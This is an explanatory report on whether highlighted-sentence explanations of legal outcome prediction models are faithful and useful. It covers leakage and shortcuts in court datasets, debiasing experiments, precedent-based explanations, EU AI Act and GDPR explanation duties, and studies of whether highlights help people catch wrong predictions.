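In the invented appeal, S3 and S5 both state that the inquiry was unfair. If a lawyer marks only S3, thinking that one such statement is enough, an extract consisting of S5 shares no sentence with the lawyer's choice and gets a Jaccard score of 0. An extract of S3 and S6, the sentence granting leave to appeal, gets 0.5. An extract that is half irrelevant therefore scores higher than one that gives a good reason in different words.

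Running the model on the lawyer's passages helps show whether the model or the extractor is at fault. If the prediction stays the same with only those passages but changes without them, the model probably uses the lawyer's reasons, and an extract that omits them is at fault. If removing them doesn't change the prediction, the model may be relying on something else, or the court may have repeated its reasons elsewhere in the text. Researchers should run this test separately for correct and incorrect predictions, since the lawyer's passages explain the court's actual decision and cannot explain why the model predicted a different one.

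There is good evidence that ISR is a bad extractor. Its sufficiency was barely better than chance, and its rules allowed fragments that no reader could understand, regardless of what the classifier had learned. MaRC is harder to diagnose because the classifier stayed fairly confident when given little more than broken phrases. The classifier may have learned to respond to such phrases in ordinary judgments too, which would be a fault in the model, or MaRC may have found odd combinations of text that affect the classifier only when the rest is missing. Ten expert judgments are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

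Lawyers have to judge whether an extract offers another valid reason. The method of Namazov and colleagues is suitable if the extracts consist of whole sentences, have the same length and look alike on the page. The lawyers should also judge sentences chosen by a colleague and sentences chosen at random, without knowing which are which. Nobody has yet done this for the Indian algorithms. Prasad and colleagues note that some sentences found by Ob-HEx but missed by the original algorithm may be meaningful, and leave asking a legal expert to future research.

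## Shortcuts and leaked outcomes in the case text

If a model relied on a bad reason, a faithful extract should show that reason. The model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the data but is not a legal reason for it, such as the sentence granting leave to appeal in the invented appeal. A model may also learn from leakage, wording that reveals the outcome because the writer already knew it.

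Leakage can be hard to notice because a leaked sentence may look like a good legal reason. S3 in the invented appeal reads "It gave him no chance to answer the charges." If the department disputed this, the papers filed before the decision would present it only as the civil servant's allegation. The flat statement is the court's finding in his favour. A lawyer would accept S3 as a reason, and the model may well have relied on it. But S3 is little help in predicting a similar pending appeal, because no court has made that finding yet.

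### Forecasting and classifying

Masha Medvedeva and her co-authors argue that most research on predicting court decisions classifies finished judgments. They reserve "forecasting" for predictions from texts that existed before anyone knew the outcome. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers claiming to predict decisions, and that many used text containing the verdict.

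Medvedeva and colleagues also tested the difference in 2021 by training models on European Court documents from before the judgment, and performance fell. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out two possible causes. The earlier documents contain no leaked outcome, but they may also lack legitimate information that the court received later.

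Whether leakage matters depends on what the extract is for. Someone looking for the reasons in a finished judgment wants the court's own reasoning, most of which remains in the ILDC texts, but a pending appeal has no such text yet. Leaving out the reasoning helps, but the account of the facts may still be slanted towards the outcome. Staff at the European Court draft the facts during the proceedings and, according to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, finalise them only after the decision.

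Forecasting a case only from filings made before the outcome is possible but harder. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) did this for American state and federal courts, predicting a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were correct for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were correct 95% to 97% of the time, but only about 5% of documents had one.

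The strongest signal was the outcome of comparable earlier cases, followed by the area of law and the types of parties. Much of this information is not in the case text, so an extractive explanation may leave out the main basis for a forecast, even one that doesn't rely on a leaked outcome.

### How much the giveaway phrases are worth

Watson and colleagues measured leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models took a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long, and predicted whether the claim won, lost or had some other result. A language model had written the summaries from finished judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome.

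At least one of two experts in employment law still found language that revealed the outcome in the input for 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "claimant failed to".

The researchers then had DeepSeek, a language model, review the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best classifier used. DeepSeek flagged 200 as likely to reveal the outcome. The table shows the results with and without these phrases.

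| What the classifier read | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All but the flagged phrases, without retraining | 60.9 |
| All but the flagged phrases, after retraining | 61.6 |

The experts read the same short texts as the models and scored about 51, lower than a classifier given only the suspected giveaways. But removing the giveaways made little difference, and Watson and colleagues conclude that models can find genuine legal signals without them.

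Both results depend on DeepSeek flagging the right phrases, which is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral student checked a sample of 30 phrases, some flagged and some not. They agreed with each other on 73%, but DeepSeek agreed with the student on only 67% and with the professor on 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, and the type of claim is known before the hearing. Some of the 56.1 may therefore come from legitimate information. Some of the retrained classifier's 61.6 may also come from leaks that DeepSeek missed.

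### The end of the judgment

Prasad and colleagues used Ob-HEx to plot where the most influential 10% of sentences fell in the 56 expert-marked ILDC cases, for two classifiers. Both classifiers relied most on the final part of the document. This is unsurprising for the XLNet classifier, since its encoder had trained only on the ends of cases. But the LEGAL-BERT classifier had trained on entire judgments and still relied most on the end, followed by the first quarter.

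The most likely explanation is leakage. Once the decision itself is removed from the text, the court's reasoning near the end is the best evidence of the outcome, so even a model trained on all parts of a judgment will learn to rely most on the last part.

The classifiers' design may also contribute. The second network reads the chunks in both directions, finishing at one end of the document in each, and such a network may retain most from the chunks it reads last. Researchers could separate the two effects by moving the final chunk to the middle and checking whether it keeps its score.

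### Predicting from the facts alone

If the court's reasoning reveals the outcome, accuracy should fall when a model reads only the facts. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tested this on ILDC in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*. They used a program to label each sentence by its role and gave the models only those labelled as facts. Their best hierarchical classifier had an F1 of 63.6, whereas Malik and colleagues had reached an accuracy of 78% on nearly complete judgments from the same collection. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the difference between them is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

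They also prompted language models with the facts alone, then added other parts of the judgment step by step. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Input | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Plus statutes and precedents | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| Plus rulings of lower courts | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Plus arguments | 72.2 | 73.7 |

This setting is more realistic than reading the whole judgment, but all the sentences still come from texts written after the decision. The statutes and precedents are those the court chose to discuss, and a lawyer preparing the appeal would not have known which ones it would choose. The language models' training data may also include some of these published judgments. Watson and colleagues warn that a model that appears to predict a result may then be recalling it.

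Later work with facts marked by people gave lower scores. For *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), ten law students marked the factual passages in judgments of the Indian Supreme Court and High Courts. About 52% of the test cases were rejections, and the best model predicted 61% of outcomes correctly. A second test set used facts that a legal website had labeled automatically. The best model on that set was trained on similar website data and reached 81% accuracy, while models trained on the students' facts reached at most 67%.

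The paper warns that the website's labels are unreliable, so some passages labelled as facts may contain the court's reasoning, and a model trained on them could learn to use it. This is only one possible explanation for the jump in accuracy, because the two test sets contain different cases. Still, a large jump in accuracy from automatically extracted facts is a good reason to read some of them.

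Comparisons of this kind can also mislead when the model does poorly even on text that gives the outcome. In *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model reached 62% accuracy on summaries of whole cases and 51% on facts alone, for cases with a single outcome. The prompt used to generate the summaries had asked for the court's ruling. A competent reader of a summary that includes the ruling should be right almost every time, so 62% suggests that the model had trouble with the task itself. For the set that included cases with mixed outcomes, accuracy was no lower on facts (54%) than on summaries (53%).

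None of these gaps measures leakage alone, because a facts-only model also lacks the arguments, the lower court's ruling and the relevant law, all of which a judge has before deciding. A fair comparison would give the model the papers the judge had at that stage, but courts rarely publish them.

### Wrong labels in a European Court dataset

Labels, as well as the text, can be a source of shortcuts. A widely used 2019 dataset by Chalkidis and colleagues records whether the European Court found any violation in each case. Namazov and colleagues checked its labels and found that most of the "non-violation" cases were mislabelled. Only 382 of the 1,024 test cases with this label, and 652 of the 3,549 training cases, were labelled correctly.

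Almost all the errors in the test set were inadmissible cases. The Court declares an application inadmissible if, for example, the applicant missed the deadline or had not first gone through the domestic courts. Namazov and colleagues exclude such cases because the Court has not examined their merits, so nobody can say whether there was a violation. The remaining errors include "implicit violations", in which the Court did find a breach but the conclusion lacked the keywords the dataset's creators had searched for. In the test set of the later dataset by Chalkidis and colleagues, which has silver rationales, 132 of the 135 non-violation labels are correct.

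A model trained on the 2019 labels can do well by learning to recognise inadmissible cases. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction* had already noticed the problem in 2022 and gives the figures for the training set:

| | Violation | "Non-violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
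| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

The differences come from the layout of the documents. In an inadmissible case, the facts section usually opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases, this information is in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The first few numbered paragraphs are also in that section, so the facts start at a higher number.

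A rule that labelled every inadmissible case "non-violation" and all others "violation" would be correct for 6,159 of the 7,100 training cases, or 87%, without any assessment of whether a state had breached anyone's rights. A rule based only on the word "represented" would be correct about 75% of the time.

We should therefore expect a faithful extract for a "non-violation" prediction to contain the sentence about the applicant's nationality and lawyer. A user might think the extraction method had failed, even though it had correctly found what the model learned from wrong labels.

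### Removing the cues with an expert's help

In the 2022 study, the researchers tried to stop their models from using such cues. Their base model, a hierarchical classifier built on LegalBERT, had an F1 of 81.2 on the 2019 data. When they deleted only the paragraph numbers from the test cases, F1 fell to 51.2. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the first model's dependence on them was unnecessary.

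Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but a word such as "represented" belongs to the text, and the length of a case is not a word at all. The researchers dealt with these cues in two steps:

1. They trained very small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words, removed the words that the trees used, and repeated the process. A specialist in the Court's case law then sorted the resulting list into legally relevant and irrelevant words. This took much less work than marking whole judgments.
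2. They added small networks that tried to detect the irrelevant words, the length of the case and the respondent state (the country accused of the violation) from the vector that represents the case. They then trained the encoder to make this detection fail.

The encoder's training objective is to minimise

outcome loss − λ₁ × (loss on words) − λ₂ × (loss on length) − λ₃ × (loss on state)

Because of the minus signs, the encoder's total loss is lower when the added networks do badly. If one of them can still identify Russia or Turkey from the vector, its own loss is low and the encoder's total is higher. Training therefore reduces the information about the state in the vector, while the outcome loss preserves whatever helps the prediction. The λ values set the balance between these two effects.

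The researchers scored paragraphs with integrated gradients and compared the highest-scoring ones with those an expert chose. The agreement figures below are R-precision, the measure that Chalkidis and colleagues used. The F1 figures are averages over outcomes or articles.

| What the model predicts | Agreement, random paragraphs | Agreement, original model | Agreement, all cues treated | F1, original | F1, all cues treated |
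|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

The original model was good at predicting whether there was any violation, but barely better than chance at finding the paragraphs the expert chose. Correcting for the cues raised agreement with the expert by 4 to 6 points in every row and changed F1 by less than 2 points. This suggests that a developer can improve which paragraphs a model relies on without losing much accuracy.

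The evidence is fairly limited, because each row rests on at most 50 expert-marked cases, with a standard error of about 3 points. Most of the improvements over deleting paragraph numbers were statistically significant on the test cases, but the one in the last row was not. Even after the treatment, more than half of the top paragraphs were ones the expert had not marked.

### Swapping the name of the lower court

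Santosh and colleagues swapped the lower court's name in the Swiss cases to test for one suspected shortcut. They measured the effect in 1,127 altered texts.

The swap changed the model's confidence by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the change. At most 4.9% of swaps turned a predicted approval into a dismissal, and at most 4.8% did the opposite. In German cases the new names mostly pushed predictions towards dismissal.

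Unlike a leaked outcome, the lower court's name is known before the decision. If the Federal Supreme Court overturns some courts more often than others, the name may help predict the outcome, though relying on it would still be a shortcut. A few of the altered texts may have contradicted themselves, for example by naming a court that could not have heard that kind of case, and these contradictions may account for some of the effect.

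More accurate models were not reliably better on this test. For Italian, a model trained on all three languages had an F1 of 70.6, compared with 67.8 for a model trained only in Italian. But when a swap lowered the probability of approval, the average fall was 6.1 points for the multilingual model and 1.6 for the Italian-only model. The multilingual model therefore depended more on the name of the court, which F1 alone would not have shown.

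### Extraction as a debugging tool

These examples are a good reason to use extracts to find faults in a model, even when the extracts are useless as justifications. If the sentence about the applicant's lawyer repeatedly appears in extracts for "non-violation", a developer can test whether the model relies on it. In the 2022 study, words that scored highly in the neural model were often the ones the decision trees had used, and inserting "represented" into a case with a violation reversed the prediction. A developer who confirms such a fault can correct the labels or the text, retrain the model and extract again.

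For this purpose the extract has to be faithful but need not be plausible. Testing the method on planted cues first can show whether it can find a simple shortcut. Collecting extracts from hundreds of cases is also better than reading them one at a time, because a mention of a lawyer looks harmless until it recurs across many of them.

Some shortcuts cannot appear in an extract, because no sentence contains them. For example, a model that predicts "non-violation" for short cases is using the length of the whole document. An extract also cannot show that a court left out facts that favoured the losing side, because it contains only sentences from the case text.

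Other shortcuts do appear, but a person has to recognise them, and experts can disagree about what counts as one. The specialist in the 2022 study classed "religious" as irrelevant because the word alone doesn't indicate the content of a legal rule. For the task of predicting violated articles, the list of irrelevant words also included "detained" and "arrested". Another lawyer might well object, since the Convention protects both religious freedom and liberty. The researchers also suspect that their treated models came to rely on other irrelevant cues, and they expect such cues to become harder to spot, even for experts.

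A shortcut is hardest to recognise when it consists of relevant text. In a cleaner European Court dataset without inadmissible cases, the Court found a violation in 85% of the training cases alleging an unfair trial and 31% of those alleging discrimination. A model can therefore predict a violation just by recognising that a case is about a trial. Its extract would consist of paragraphs about hearings and delays, which a lawyer would probably approve of. Exposing the shortcut requires checking whether the model can tell fair trials from unfair ones.

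## What courts and the law require of such explanations

A judgment states a rule, finds the facts, applies the rule to them and answers the losing side's arguments, so a lawyer's approval of an extract does not make it a legal reason. In the invented appeal, the court might rely on a rule like Article 311 of the Indian Constitution, under which the state generally cannot dismiss a civil servant without giving him a reasonable opportunity to answer the charges. The department might reply that the dismissed employee received notice of a hearing and did not attend.

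| Part of the judgment | In the invented appeal | What an extract can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A civil servant must have a chance to answer the charges | The rule, if the text quotes it, which a facts section rarely does |
| Findings of fact | He had no such chance | S3 and S5, although before the decision these are only his allegations |
| Application | The inquiry broke the rule, so the dismissal cannot stand | Nothing, unless the court has already written this part |
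| Answer to the losing side | The department has not proved that he received the notice | Usually nothing, because the program looks for sentences that favour the predicted outcome |

Even if a long extract from a finished judgment included all four parts, high scores for its sentences would not show that the model had connected the parts. In a pending case, a classifier cannot apply the rule because it outputs only a probability.

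When a court relies on a rule, it also commits itself to applying that rule in later cases. If one dismissal is unlawful because there was no hearing, the next dismissal without a hearing should be unlawful too, unless the court can point to a relevant difference. An influence score creates no such commitment, since the same sentence can score high in one appeal and close to zero in another.

A court can breach the right to a fair trial by failing to answer the losing side's arguments. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish court had ordered a tenant's eviction without addressing his argument that the landlord's claim was out of time. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because, although a court need not answer every argument in detail, the tenant's argument could have decided the case. A list of sentences supporting the eviction would not have answered his argument,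 even if it accurately reflected how a model predicted the outcome.

### Explaining a prediction by precedent

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, argue that highlighting facts is the wrong kind of explanation for lawyers because no accepted legal theory describes how a single word or sentence affects an outcome. Lawyers routinely argue from precedent, the earlier cases that a court follows or distinguishes, so Valvoda and Cotterell explain a prediction by the training cases that influenced it.

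The direct method would be to remove one training case, retrain the model and see how the loss on the new case changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, this would mean retraining more than 8,000 times. Valvoda and Cotterell use influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving an old case z slightly more weight:

influence of z on new case z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the old case, which gives the direction in which that case pushes the model's parameters. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss and measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(z′) converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the new case.

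The researchers compared these scores with the precedents in European Court cases. They call a precedent "applied" if the earlier case had the same outcome as the new one and "distinguished" if it had a different outcome. They defined precedents both narrowly, as only the cases that the judges cited, and broadly, as every earlier case in which applicants had claimed breaches of the same articles. The table gives Spearman correlations for two models built on LEGAL-BERT. One model predicts only whether there was a breach of each article, while the other also separates failed claims from claims that nobody made.

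| Earlier cases | Two-outcome model | Three-outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| Same claims, breach found in both cases | 0.180 | 0.078 |
| Same claims, no breach in either case | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Same claims, breach found only in the earlier case | −0.026 | 0.020 |
| Same claims, breach found only in the new case | −0.023 | 0.004 |
| Cited by the judges, breach found in both cases | 0.013 | 0.008 |
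| All types together | 0.157 | 0.085 |

The highest correlation, 0.180, is limited evidence of legal reasoning. It could arise without any grasp of precedent, because any classifier should learn most from old cases that resemble the new one and have the same label. Distinguishing a case requires more skill, because a lawyer has to explain why two similar disputes should end differently. The correlations for distinguished cases are near zero or negative.

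The low figures for cited cases are also hard to interpret. If a judgment cites 3 of 8,000 earlier cases, even a model that ranked those three above all the others would have a correlation of only about 0.03, because almost all of the ranking is of cases the judgment doesn't cite. However, Valvoda and Cotterell found the same trends with a separate measure based on retrieving precedents.

More accurate models did not follow precedent more closely. The most accurate of the four models had an F1 of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate had an F1 of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.137. The two-outcome model was also worse at distinguishing failed claims for articles with many training cases than for articles with few. The researchers conclude that more data probably won't solve the problem, and they propose models that explicitly retrieve the precedents they rely on.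 They describe the current models as "highly unsuitable for real-world deployment".

Precedents would give an opposing lawyer something familiar to contest. But a ranked list of cases, much like a ranked list of sentences, omits the rule an old case stands for and the similarity that makes the case relevant. The European Court was also an odd place to test a theory about binding precedent, because it usually follows its earlier judgments but is not formally bound by them. Large language models can cite cases and state rules, but their verdicts often do not depend on the authorities they name.

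### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III. Point 8 of that annex covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A program that predicts the outcome of an appeal for a judge and highlights the supporting sentences fits this description. It still counts as high-risk if the judge reviews its output. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of draft European Commission guidelines, human involvement is a duty for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system counts as one.

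Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems from the high-risk duties if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only perform a preparatory task. The Act's recitals list indexing and searching files among such tasks. A tool that finds every passage about an inquiry may therefore be exempt, while one that adds "appeal likely to succeed" probably would not be.

Two of these duties bear directly on highlighted sentences:

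- **Transparency (Article 13).** Providers must make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover its accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. Highlights could be part of this, but a court would also need to know how often the predictions are wrong and whether the highlights are faithful.
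- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override it. Highlights help only if they make errors easier to notice. A plausible but unfaithful extract would do the opposite.

Neither duty applied in December 2026. The Act had set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems covered quality management, so providers had none for transparency or human oversight.

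Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system put into service before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The grace period covers a type of system, not just individual copies, so a court could apparently install another copy of an old program in 2028 without triggering the new duties.

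### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act lets a person affected by a decision demand clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, points out that the duty to explain falls on the user of the system, here the court, not on the company that built it.

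Highlighted sentences would not be enough to explain the system's role in a decision. The court would also have to disclose whether the judge saw the prediction before forming a view and how much weight the judge gave it. The main elements of the decision are the court's own findings and legal reasons, which a properly reasoned judgment already contains. The highlighted sentences might help explain the system's role by showing what influenced the prediction, but only if someone had tested their faithfulness.

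Litigants may not be able to use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended article on dates, do not include Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The grace period for existing systems may also cover Article 86, since it suspends the whole regulation for them, not just particular duties. If so, someone judged with the help of a program that a court already uses might have to wait until 2030. A court could interpret the provisions differently.

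The companies' duty to supply instructions starts in December 2027, as does the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is assisting in decisions about them. Until then, a litigant may not know there is anything to ask about, and the court may not have the information to answer.

### The ruling on automated credit decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit insufficient.

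The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

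A plain list of highlighted sentences would probably fail this test because it does not explain how the sentences affected the result. Occlusion comes closer because it can show that hiding S3 and S5 together reverses the prediction in the invented appeal. But hiding a fact is different from changing it. It is less useful to tell someone "your appeal would probably have failed if the text had not mentioned the missing hearing" than "it would probably have failed if you had been heard". To support the second statement, the program has to run the model on a version of the case edited so that the hearing took place, much as lawyers edited decisive facts in the experiment for *JPO*.

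The ruling has limited direct effect on courts because the right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, which excludes cases that a judge really decides. However, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the same Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Having a judge sign off on predictions would therefore not necessarily avoid the duty to explain.

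### Court policies in India and England

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued a policy that forbids judges and staff in its district courts to use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited tasks under human supervision, and courts must keep records of that use. Under this policy, a court could not base a decision on a predicted outcome, however good the explanation. Judges and staff might be allowed to use highlighting to find passages in a file, if the High Court had approved the tool and a person checked the results. The policy does not bind the Supreme Court of India, whose judgments make up ILDC.

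Judges in England and Wales have guidance on using AI, not a ban. The judiciary first published *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The guidance lists summarising text as a potentially useful task but warns judges to check the summary. It recommends against using AI chatbots for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, and they don't generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

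Extracts meet the demand for verification better than summaries because the reader can find each sentence in the file. But checking that a sentence is genuine does not show what the program left out. And if judges need not disclose preparatory work, a litigant in England may never learn that the judge used a prediction, let alone see the sentences it was based on.

### Whether highlights help people decide

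All these duties assume that an explanation helps someone understand or check a decision. Branting and colleagues tested this in *Semi-Supervised Methods for Explainable Legal Prediction* (2019) and a longer version, *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction* (2021). They trained a network on disputes over internet domain names and used its attention weights to highlight text. In an experiment with 61 people, the highlights did not measurably improve the speed or accuracy of the participants' decisions.

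Highlights may still be useful, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and attention weights are a weak guide to what influenced a prediction. Branting and colleagues then turned to a method in which people label the legal role of sentences in a small sample of cases and a program extends the labels to similar sentences. The method's explanations can refer to legal issues, but it needs some of the annotation that the other methods avoid.

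Norkute and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, had more success with an easier task. Their participants reviewed machine-written summaries of legal documents. They worked significantly faster when attention scores were used to highlight parts of the source, but not when the highlights came from another method meant to show where the summary came from. They also reported more trust in the model. Faster review is useful, but greater trust is good only if people still notice bad summaries. Checking a summary against its source is also different from judging whether a predicted outcome is right.

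Studies outside the courts have examined wrong predictions more directly. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick asked people to judge social media posts with advice from an unreliable model. Highlighted words made the task less demanding but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations for product reviews and for questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even for the admission test, where experts had written the explanations in prose instead of highlighting words.

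Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a model is right in 78 of 100 appeals, and reviewers accept 80% of its predictions regardless of whether they are right. They reach the correct outcome in about 67 cases, including 4.4 in which they overrule a wrong prediction. If highlights raise acceptance to 90%, the number of correct outcomes rises to about 72, but reviewers now catch only 2.2 of the 22 wrong predictions. The highlights seem to help while the review gets worse at its main job. (Accepting every prediction would give 78 correct outcomes and catch no errors at all.)

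A test for courts should therefore report the share of wrong predictions that people catch. It should compare lawyers who see no prediction, a prediction alone, a prediction with extracted sentences, and a prediction with randomly chosen sentences. If random sentences raise trust as much as extracted ones, highlighting persuades people regardless of which sentences are highlighted.

### Four uses and their risks

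The same extract can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

| Use | What the extract must do | Main risk | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in a long file | Cover the relevant passages for both sides | The reader misses what the program omitted | Count the omissions in files that lawyers have marked |
| Auditing a model | Show what moved the predictions | Repeated or document-wide cues stay hidden | Plant known cues and collect extracts from many cases |
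| Advising a litigant | Show which facts affect the forecast | The client drops a good claim because of a shortcut | Forecast real cases from papers filed before the decision |
| Supporting a judge's decision | Be faithful, legally relevant and fair to both sides | The judge adopts a wrong prediction and finds reasons for it | Measure how many wrong predictions judges catch |

Influence on a predicted outcome is a poor criterion for finding passages. A judge looking for evidence about the inquiry wants all of it, including the department's claim that it sent a notice. A tool that searches for passages relevant to the judge's question, without using the predicted outcome, should work better and is easier to test.

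Auditing carries the least risk to litigants because the reader of the extract is looking for faults in the model.

Legal advice affects a litigant's rights, but the litigant can get a second opinion and a judge still hears the case. Valvoda and Cotterell note that lawyers must give dependable advice and that clients can sue them for negligence. A lawyer should therefore not pass on a forecast without independent reasons for it. Lawyers can also be tempted to edit a filing until the program's forecast improves, though the edits may not strengthen the argument.

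Such a tool would probably fall outside point 8 of Annex III, which concerns use by or for judicial authorities. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that shows credit applicants how their answers may affect their chance of approval is not high-risk if it plays no part in the lender's assessment. The law may therefore require the least from tools whose users, often people without a lawyer, are least able to judge the output.

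### Use with review, or no use in adjudication

Supporters of predictions that a judge reviews can point to backlogs and human error. A clerk who reads a thousand pages will also miss passages, and a prediction that conflicts with a judge's draft could prompt the judge to look again at the passages in the extract. This argument is strongest if the judge records a provisional decision before seeing the prediction, reads the whole file, and sees the best passages against the prediction as well as those for it. The judge would still write the reasons, and the parties could appeal against them.

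Opponents doubt that review works as intended. A busy judge may look at the prediction first, then use the highlighted sentences to write a judgment that reaches the same result. The published reasons could be legally sound without revealing that the prediction decided the matter. An appeal court would review those reasons and never see the shortcut behind the prediction. Better extracts could make this worse, because a judge can more easily write a convincing judgment from good passages than from a sentence about leave to appeal. A model trained on past decisions may also favour outcomes that were common in them, and judgments written with its help could become training data for the next model.

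Showing judges the prediction only after they have reached a provisional decision answers part of this objection, because the prediction can no longer shape their first view. It could still make a judge abandon a correct view, and a court under pressure to save time would be tempted to skip the provisional decision. Requiring that decision also removes most of the time saved, which was the main reason for using the program. Courts have good reason to keep outcome predictions out of pending cases until an experiment with judges shows that they catch wrong predictions at least as often with the extracts as without them. Meanwhile, courts can still use separately tested search tools to find passages in the file.
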